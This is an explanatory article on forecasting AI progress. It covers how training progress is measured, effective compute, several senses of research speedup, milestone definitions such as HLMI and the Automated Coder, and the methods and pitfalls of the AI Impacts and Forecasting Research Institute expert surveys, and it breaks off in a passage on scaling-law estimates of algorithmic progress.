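# Forecasting AI progress: expert surveys, measured acceleration and timeline models

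## What is being forecast and the quantities involved

AI forecasting estimates when artificial intelligence will reach given levels of ability, especially that of human experts. Published estimates differ widely. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 2,778 researchers answered, gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2047. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to overtake the best human AI researchers during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The estimates differ partly because the two groups disagree about the future, but also because they were forecasting different events and drew on evidence that measures different kinds of speed.

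### How a language model is trained

The forecasts mostly concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. In pretraining, the first of two main training stages, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

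Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training stage. Researchers take the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, average the logarithms of those probabilities, and reverse the sign. A lower loss is better. A model that always gives the right continuation a one-in-four chance scores 1.39, and raising that chance to one in two lowers the score to 0.69. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that losses are comparable only between models tested on the same text, and that OpenAI used one fixed dataset from its own codebase for all 13 of its models whose losses it published in November 2026.

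The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Pretraining loss does not measure what this stage adds. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively.

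Forecasters therefore also test finished models. Single benchmarks, the field's standard tests, become less useful as models approach full marks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has an internal version called AECI. Another measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a person would need, and the AI may finish much sooner. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds, and GPT-5, from 2025, had one of around three hours.

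Three inputs drive improvement on all these measures: compute, research labour and algorithms. Compute is the amount of arithmetic a developer's chips perform. The same chips are used for large training runs and for the many smaller experiments that come before them. Research labour is the work of designing and interpreting those experiments, done by people and increasingly by AI systems. Algorithms are the methods used to build the next model. Developing them takes both compute and research labour, so faster researchers do not translate directly into faster-improving models.

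### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets a model reach a given capability with less training compute. The name is a little misleading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the gain may come from better training data, such as filtered web pages and text written by other models, rather than from new algorithms.

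Researchers use effective compute to put better methods and bigger computers on one scale. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives the example of new techniques that halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance each year, which alone would double effective compute every 12 months. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms double effective compute roughly every eight months.

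A hypothetical developer triples both its training compute and its efficiency each year. In the first year, its largest training run uses 1 unit of compute. A year later, the run uses 3 units, and each unit achieves three times as much as it would have with the old methods. The new model is as capable as one the developer could have trained the year before with 9 units. The factors multiply, so after two years effective compute is 81 times its starting level. If the developer had bought no new chips, effective compute would still have tripled each year.

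Forecasters express growth in effective compute as multiples because capability tends to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute grows by the same factor. Using a single multiplier for efficiency is a simplification because it assumes that a new method helps small and large training runs equally. Epoch AI points to evidence that some of the most important methods help large runs more.

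### Four kinds of speed

When someone reports that AI has made research "four times faster", the claim could refer to any of four quantities.

Task speedup, the narrowest of these quantities, is the time a person needs for one task without AI divided by the time with it. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the productive work of engineers or researchers across their whole job, and coding uplift is the same factor for coding alone. The rate of algorithmic progress is how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. Acceleration of AI progress is the present rate of capability improvement divided by an earlier reference rate.

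An imaginary laboratory illustrates how much these quantities can differ. Its researchers work 40 hours a week and spend 20 of them writing code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assumes the same split. Suppose an AI tool makes coding 4x faster but helps with nothing else. The 20 hours of coding shrink to 5, the other 20 hours are unchanged, and a week's work now takes 25 hours. Labour uplift is 40 divided by 25, or 1.6x. The researchers would probably change their mix of work, though, because code now takes less time to write. Under a standard economic formula that lets extra code substitute for some of the scarcer activities, the uplift is 2x.

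At the lower figure, researchers work 1.6x faster but have no more chips for their experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives labour slightly more weight than compute in producing better algorithms, and on those weights algorithmic progress in the imaginary laboratory speeds up by about 1.3x. The post estimates that algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress. The rest comes from larger training runs, which faster coding doesn't enlarge, so overall progress speeds up by about 1.2x. The weights are guesses, but the range that the post calls plausible gives an overall speedup of between 1.1x and 1.3x. Even if AI made every part of the job 4x faster, including meetings and thinking, Redwood Research would expect overall progress to be only about 1.75x faster.

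The same arithmetic works in reverse, where a modest speed-up in progress implies a large labour uplift. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. That doubling includes every cause of faster progress. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the part due to AI is 1.7x, and they warn that this does not mean employees are 1.7x more productive. On Redwood Research's weights, a 1.7x speed-up would require a labour uplift of about 3.7x.

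Redwood Research's preferred measure of labour uplift is serial labour acceleration. This is the number X at which a company would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to give them up and have everyone work X times faster at everything. Multiplying the number of staff by X is worth much less, because extra people cannot replace speed in work that has to happen in sequence. The share of work that AI does is an even poorer guide to uplift, because a company whose AI writes 90% of the code may be well short of a tenfold uplift.

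People also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Kwa mentions colleagues at METR who redid a project's entire statistical method just for one sanity check. AI may greatly speed up such a task even if the task has little value. In METR's (2026) survey of AI tool users, the median respondent reported working 3x faster, but the median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

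### The milestones

Forecasters once asked mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do almost everything. The term is too vague for a precise date, so the surveys and models mostly use five narrower milestones.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Machines working unaided do every task better and at lower cost than human workers |
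| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | For any occupation, engineers could build machines that do it better and at lower cost than people |
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would prefer to rely on AI alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI |
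| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work |

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are milestones from the AI Impacts surveys. For HLMI, respondents are asked to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to exclude jobs such as jury service where being human is essential. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and the two milestones should arrive at about the same time. Respondents in 2023 nevertheless gave FAOL even odds of arriving by 2116, 69 years later than HLMI, a gap that is better evidence of how people answer survey questions than of how machines will progress.

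The other three come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the gaps between them have technological causes. An Automated Coder could implement any experiment it was given but still lack research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets the SAR threshold at the taste a company would have if all its researchers were as skilled as its best one. The time from AC to SAR depends on how good the AI's taste already is when coding becomes fully automatic, how quickly that taste improves, and whether a shortage of chips for experiments slows a laboratory that suddenly has unlimited programmers.

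TED-AI requires a broad range of abilities. In the model, an AI qualifies if, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely. A system could be excellent at inventing training methods and still fail this test because it reads images badly, for example. HLMI is more demanding still, because "every task" includes plumbing and surgery, and machines must also do them more cheaply than people. Cheap and capable robots could arrive years after an AI that outthinks every expert, unless that AI could design them very quickly.

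In December 2025, Lifland, one of the model's developers, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder in less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would follow in less than three years. Superintelligence here means AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### What a median date means

A forecast of this kind is a probability distribution that gives, for every date, the chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. The median is the date at which that chance reaches 50%. The median alone conveys very little about the rest of the distribution, as three forecasts for the Automated Coder show. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published them in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August 2026, and they assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

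| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by (median) | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Halstead agree about the chance of a very early arrival, and their medians are only 14 months apart, but their 90% dates differ by almost twenty years. An Automated Coder arriving in 2035 would be a serious miss for Kokotajlo's forecast but well within the range of the other two.

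All three distributions have a long tail towards later years, because a milestone that has not happened yet cannot arrive before today but could be decades away. The most likely year, the mode, is therefore earlier than the median. This led to a well-known misunderstanding of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

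To calculate its survey medians, AI Impacts asked each respondent for three year-probability pairs, fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs, and averaged the curves. The 2047 figure for HLMI is the year when the average curve reaches 50%. It is not a typical respondent's answer, and it doesn't show how widely the individual curves differ.

### Two routes to a date

One way to get a distribution is to ask experts. They can weigh considerations that no data series captures, such as whether current methods lack something essential. The AI Futures Project objects that experts are far from a consensus and that most seem to have given the question little thought.

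The alternative is to extrapolate a measurement. This requires a quantity that has been measured over time, an assumption about how its trend continues, and a threshold that stands for the milestone. For example, if time horizons double every six or seven months, the rate that Understanding AI uses, then going from GPT-5's three hours to a 40-hour working week takes a little under four doublings, or about two years. The threshold is harder to set because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo, writing about the AI Futures Project's model, wondered whether completing month-long tasks 80% of the time would be enough, or whether the horizon should be a hundred years.

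Someone has to settle such questions by judgement, so the second route still depends partly on the first. The model's developers state that only some of its settings are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. They also adjust its results when making their own forecasts. In December 2025, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder using Lifland's settings. He moved his personal forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

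## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasting panels

Researchers have surveyed experts about when AI will reach future milestones since at least 2009. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one of the best-known surveys in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote to 549 people, and 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom defined the term as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a much lower bar than AI Impacts later set for the same term.

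The choice of respondents may have affected the results as much as the definition did. Of the 170 respondents, 115 had attended one of two conferences, one on the philosophy and theory of AI and the other on artificial general intelligence (AGI). People who attend an AGI conference are unlikely to think AGI is centuries away. Müller and Bostrom also wrote to the 100 most cited authors in AI. Only 29 replied, and their median estimate was 2050.

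### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at leading AI venues, whatever they worked on, rather than hand-picking a group. The 2016 and 2022 surveys used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 survey added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, as well as the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
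|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The venues added in 2023 do not explain the jump. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that respondents from the original two conferences, 58% of the 2023 sample, gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

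Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 of the same tasks in 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. On average, the forecast dates moved one year earlier, though 11 of the 32 moved later. Near dates have less room to move than distant ones, but if respondents had based their HLMI date on when AI would gain the abilities it requires, a 13-year change in that date should have come with larger changes in the task forecasts.

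For the 2023 round, AI Impacts had working email addresses for 18,459 authors, and 2,778 people answered at least one question. A pilot had shown that authors replied much more often when offered $50, so AI Impacts offered it to everyone. To keep the questionnaire to about 16 minutes, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of questions. The HLMI date is therefore based on answers from 1,714 people, the FAOL date on 774, and the date for each narrower task on about 250.

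Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities form). The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years form). The fixed-probabilities group reached a 50% chance after 17 years and the fixed-years group after 34, although a respondent with settled beliefs would give the same forecast in either form.

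AI Impacts did not know which wording of the question gave more accurate forecasts, so it weighted them equally. The 2047 date is therefore a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057. The two wordings, both reasonable, produced forecasts about 17 years apart, a larger difference than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

To pool the answers, AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's answers and averaged the resulting curves. Gamma distributions start at zero in the present and can stretch far into the future. Averaging them can produce odds that no respondent gave. For example, if there were only two respondents, and one gave HLMI a 90% chance of arriving by 2033 while the other gave it a 10% chance, the average curve would reach 50% in 2033.

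The same thing can happen at the early end. The pooled 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, but a confident minority could have produced most of that 10%, so a typical researcher may have thought it less likely.

When cleaning the data, AI Impacts entered answers of "never" as 100 million years and checked that the exact number made no difference. It discarded answers from about 200 people who gave a milestone a lower probability of being reached by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. They were about 7% of the respondents who answered timing questions, and all had published at a leading AI venue.

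The journal version of the 2023 results appeared in October 2025, but researchers answered the survey in October 2023, before the first reasoning models. There appear to be no published results from a later round. Grace and colleagues note that the median date for general AI on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. The 2047 figure is best read as what researchers thought a year after ChatGPT appeared.

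### Why tasks and occupations came out decades apart

The gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) was 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so no individual contradicted themselves. The two groups should have held similar views, so the gap must come from the questions.

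One difference is that only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Another is that the people asked about FAOL had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, before estimating when machines would be able to do every job.

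Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the same paper, list the jobs that respondents expected to be automated last. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", which includes work like the respondents' own, with 91 answers, followed by the life, physical and social sciences with 77. Grace and colleagues also suspect two misreadings, based on trial runs of the questions. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", and they may estimate when employers will adopt the machines, although the question asked only about feasibility.

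Grace and colleagues do not know which explanation is right. The instruction about disruption seems unlikely to explain a 69-year gap unless respondents thought a collapse of science was quite likely. If the warm-up questions made respondents think of obstacles they would otherwise have overlooked, 2116 is the better-considered answer, but if respondents were estimating when adoption would happen, they were answering a different question from the one AI Impacts asked.

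The gap between the 50% dates also exaggerates the difference in belief. The 10% dates are only ten years apart, 2027 and 2037. The HLMI curve takes 20 years to climb from 10% to 50%, or about two percentage points a year, while the FAOL curve takes 79 years, or about half a point a year. Lowering everyone's probability by five points would therefore delay the 50% date by about a decade on the FAOL curve, but by only two or three years on the HLMI curve.

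AI Impacts obtained a third estimate by asking people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, and projecting that rate forward. For example, someone who had seen a third of the distance covered in ten years would have 20 years to go. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because the median describes a typical area of AI, and machines can do every task only when the slowest area has reached human-level performance.

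### What researchers expected about acceleration

Three of the 2023 questions were about an intelligence explosion, in which AI that does research speeds up the development of better AI. About 300 people answered each. The first was about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. According to AI Impacts, 29% of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about even odds, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

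The other two questions were about what would follow HLMI. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. The median probabilities for machines vastly better than people at every profession were 10% within two years and 60% within 30.

Those answers are far more cautious than the forecast of Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder in less than three years. He also starts counting earlier, because an AI that can replace programmers is much less capable than one that does every task better than people. Much of the dispute over AI timelines is about what happens after such a milestone, and the survey dates provide little information about that.

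Among the medians for these questions, the only one that has changed since 2016 is the chance of vastly superior machines within 30 years of HLMI, which rose from 50% to 60%. The events of 2022 and 2023 led researchers to expect HLMI sooner, but apparently did not change what they expected it to lead to.

AI Impacts also asked respondents how much slower AI progress would have been if one input had been halved over the previous decade: researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, work on training data, funding, or algorithmic progress. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. They still thought every input had contributed substantially.

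The comparison between inputs was uneven, so this result counts less than it first appears to against the idea that AI researchers working for AI companies would speed things up a great deal. The question supposed that computing costs had fallen only half as far on a logarithmic scale. If costs had really fallen a hundredfold, they would have fallen only tenfold in this scenario, and the same money would have bought a tenth as much computing rather than half as much. Respondents were therefore weighing a large cut in one input against modest cuts in the others. Many also answered 0% or 100%, which Grace and colleagues take as a sign that some misunderstood the question.

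Most respondents thought progress had been speeding up. In 2023, 60% said their area had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% said the first half. The median respondent had worked in the area for only five years, so both halves were short and recent. In 2016, well before ChatGPT, 67% had said progress was faster in the second half.

### A panel that answers every month

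AI Impacts drew a fresh sample for each survey, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has questioned the same people repeatedly since the summer of 2025. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people who work in the AI industry or on policy. The panel, known as LEAP, also includes 60 superforecasters, who earned the name through their accuracy in earlier tournaments on geopolitical questions, and 1,400 members of the public. The institute recruited many of the public group from keen participants in earlier studies and weights the group's answers to match the US population.

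In LEAP's first wave, participants rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with the credit card at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. LEAP repeated the question nine months later in Wave 8 (April 20 to May 11, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both waves, so the differences reflect changes of mind rather than a change of sample. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

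Wave 8 also asked about AGI, which the institute defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

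The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree on AGI this century. Half of the remaining 80% is 40%, so the overall chance by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%, and it reaches 50% only in the later 2050s. This calculation is rough, because medians from separate questions do not combine exactly.

The result is also surprising when compared with the AI Impacts survey. LEAP's AGI needs no robots, can be worse than the best people and may cost five times as much, so it should come well before HLMI. Yet LEAP's experts in 2026 gave it a later date than AI Impacts respondents gave HLMI in 2023. The two samples differ, and LEAP requires that the system be on sale and that a panel agree it qualifies. LEAP also describes its milestone in terms of occupations, and AI Impacts respondents gave a much later date when their question was worded that way.

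The panel was more confident about the near future. Its members estimated when an AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, a stricter test than the usual 50% time horizon. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups expected the 80% time horizon to reach between three and four hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured one model's 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

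In Wave 4, an earlier survey wave from November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI research and development, including questions relevant to whether AI could set off a rapid rise in its own capabilities. Its paper *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median forecasts that mostly describe steady growth. Experts expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030. They expected the value of leading AI companies per employee to rise by about 40% over roughly five years, to $20 million. A much larger rise might be expected if AI were about to do most of the work in those companies, though the figure also depends on share prices and hiring.

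In Wave 4, the institute observed that experts tended to predict more progress than superforecasters when the two groups disagreed. But by Wave 8, superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for both eight-hour tasks and AGI.

### The 23% chance that was not a probability

LEAP's most widely discussed question has three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform much. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The moderate scenario is between the two. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

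The survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Bouchard pointed out that the institute had reported these predictions of a vote as the experts' probabilities for the scenarios themselves.

An expert's forecast of the panel's vote can differ from the probability they give the scenario itself. One imaginary expert thinks there is a 30% chance that AI in 2030 will fit the rapid description. She expects 70% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it does and 5% if it does not, so her forecast of the vote is 30% of 70 plus 70% of 5, or 24.5%. A second imaginary expert is certain that AI will fall between the moderate and rapid descriptions, a little closer to the moderate one. He expects about a quarter of the panel to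 choose "rapid", so he answers 25%, even though he gives the rapid scenario as written almost no chance.

Both experts give nearly the same answer despite having very different beliefs, so readers can't infer the beliefs from the answer. If panellists expected their colleagues to agree almost unanimously in 2030, the forecast share would be close to a probability. The more disagreement they expected, the less reliable it would be as a guide to that probability. The question also asked for the closest match, so a year in which AI outcompeted every programmer but cured no diseases might still count as rapid.

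The survey asked respondents to predict a vote among the panel because no measurement can settle whether the world resembles a paragraph about novels, cancer and software. Forecasters have little reason to be careful when nobody can determine whether they were right. A vote produces a definite result, but respondents have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology.

The institute accepted the criticism and changed the white paper, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that AI most closely mirrors a rapid scenario matching some of the claims. The later question on AGI also depends on the panel's future judgement, but it asks for the probability that more than half of the panellists will agree. Its answer is therefore the probability of a vote, whereas the 23% is an expected share of panellists.

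In February 2026, the institute published a blog post on when superforecasters expected AI to beat the institute's forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the post made the superforecasters look bullish and left out qualifications from the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the reputation of human forecasters, but its advice to read the full reports is sound for anyone quoting LEAP.

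The scenarios are easier to interpret when the institute uses them as conditions. In Waves 9 and 10, between May and July 2026, it asked forecasters to predict what would follow if AI progress by 2030 was slow, or if it was rapid, without having to estimate how likely either case was.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's Wave 9 estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity. The estimates were 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 0.08% and 1% if it is slow.

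### Economists and the effects of faster AI

The economic forecasts in Wave 10 are restrained. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with a recent average of about 2%. The median expert gave only a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more.

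Those experts were imagining a world in which AI had matched or surpassed the best people across cognitive and physical work by 2030. They still expected the economy, after two decades of such AI, to grow more slowly than China's did in its fastest years. Either they think something other than intelligence limits growth, or they did not fully take in the scenario. Someone who expects AI to make all research ten times faster would probably say the second is more likely.

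The institute also ran a separate study focused on economists, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), to find out what they predicted and why. It surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and AI policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). Economists are well placed to judge how AI capabilities translate into economic growth, while AI researchers know more about how soon those capabilities will arrive. Asking both groups the same questions shows where their expertise leads them to different answers.

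The survey was open from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. Late respondents had seen AI systems that early respondents had not, so some of the differences between answers may reflect when people took part.

A smaller study dealt more directly with AI that speeds up AI research. METR (2025) and the institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to suppose that AI systems had achieved certain results, then predict how much progress would accelerate and how this would affect society. This method is useful because people often agree on a measurement but disagree about what it implies. METR ran the pilot because some people expect automated AI research to transform the economy, while others doubt the effects would be so dramatic. Eighteen people are too few to show how common either view is, but their answers can help identify which future measurements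 would change somebody's mind.

### How far the answers can be trusted

Only 15% of the authors whom AI Impacts reached in 2023 took part. If people who expect AI soon are more willing to answer surveys about it, the forecast dates will be too early. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic in its invitations only as the future of AI progress, paying participants, and sending at least four reminders. Once people had started the survey, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

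AI Impacts also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who had responded as among those who had not, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. More senior researchers gave similar probabilities of extremely bad outcomes to other respondents, which suggests that their lower response rate did not distort that result.

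These checks make a large bias towards enthusiasts unlikely. The shortage of people from industry is more troubling, because companies build the most capable systems and see them first. A survey of published authors also misses staff whose employers do not let them publish. These gaps probably made the 2023 dates later than a survey of the whole field would have produced, but nobody has measured the effect.

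The effects of wording are harder to dismiss. Different wording changed the forecast date for HLMI by 17 years in one comparison and separated the dates for two almost identical milestones by 69 years in another. In a 2023 study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Showing people the odds of other unlikely events greatly lowered their estimates. Experts who work with numbers may be less suggestible, but the AI Impacts results show that wording affects their answers too.

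The average of many people's forecasts can be accurate even when the individual forecasts are not, if their errors are independent and cancel out. But a misleading question biases everyone's answers in the same direction, and a larger sample does not correct this.

A better reply is to give more weight to changes between surveys than to the forecast dates themselves. AI Impacts kept its wording nearly identical between rounds, so any distortion should affect each round about equally. In 2023, even the group that gave later dates put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined forecast a year earlier. Researchers had come to expect it sooner, whether or not the 2047 forecast is accurate. Changes are an imperfect guide too, because the forecast for full automation of labor moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, although AI capabilities had not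 declined, and then moved 48 years earlier.

Building AI may not make someone good at predicting when it will advance. Researchers know which problems have stayed hard despite effort and which recent successes are shallow, but they have no special training in forecasting, and most had given the subject little attention. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. AI Impacts cites that figure as evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey, but it is equally evidence that the typical respondent answered quickly.

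People with a record of good forecasting are the natural alternative to AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with specialists in subjects including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Subject knowledge and general forecasting skill seem about equally useful over three years, but neither group has a track record on thirty-year forecasts.

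Respondents' answers also vary with where they studied. In 2023, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys had shown a similar difference between Asia and North America. All of them had published at the same venues and could read the same papers. Where researchers studied as undergraduates is not evidence of when machines will overtake people, so some of the spread in expert opinion must come from something other than the technology.

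## How much progress comes from better algorithms

AI Impacts collected researchers' guesses about how much slower AI would have advanced with less algorithmic progress. Other researchers have tried to measure algorithmic progress directly, by estimating how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Their estimates range from less than 2x a year to 60x a year, mainly because they count different things as algorithms and study models of different sizes.

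### One target, reached at different dates

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of performance and compare the least compute needed to reach it at different dates. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in 2020. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, on a large collection of labelled photographs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* describes how they rebuilt popular open-source models from later years and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute by 2019. The compute required therefore fell by about 1.7x a year, or halved every 15 months.

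The main attraction of this calculation is that it needs no statistical model, but the result applies to only one target. Hernandez and Brown also found that in English-to-French translation, a 2017 transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute. That is an improvement of almost 4x a year, more than double the rate for images. Targets also become less useful over time. Matching AlexNet now takes so little compute that the test would miss any method that helps only large models.

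### Estimating a rate from hundreds of models

Researchers seldom train language models to a shared target, so *Algorithmic progress in language models* infers the rate from models that differ in size, date and performance. It starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it learns from:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of pieces of text in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite model and finite data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly that extra loss shrinks as N and D grow.

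Better methods enter the formula as a bonus that grows with time:

L = E + A / (N·e^(gt))^α + B / (D·e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective model size and the effective amount of data. Once e^(gt) reaches 2, for example, a new model with one billion parameters does as well as an old one with two billion. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h. The compute needed to reach a given loss therefore halves every ln 2 / (g + h) years.

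The team gathered published results for 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023, tested on three standard collections of text. It then found the values of A, B, α, β, g and h that best reproduced the losses. It let A and B differ between the collections but used the same exponents and rates of progress for all three. The team compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. The version it preferred drops E, which it could not estimate reliably from the data.

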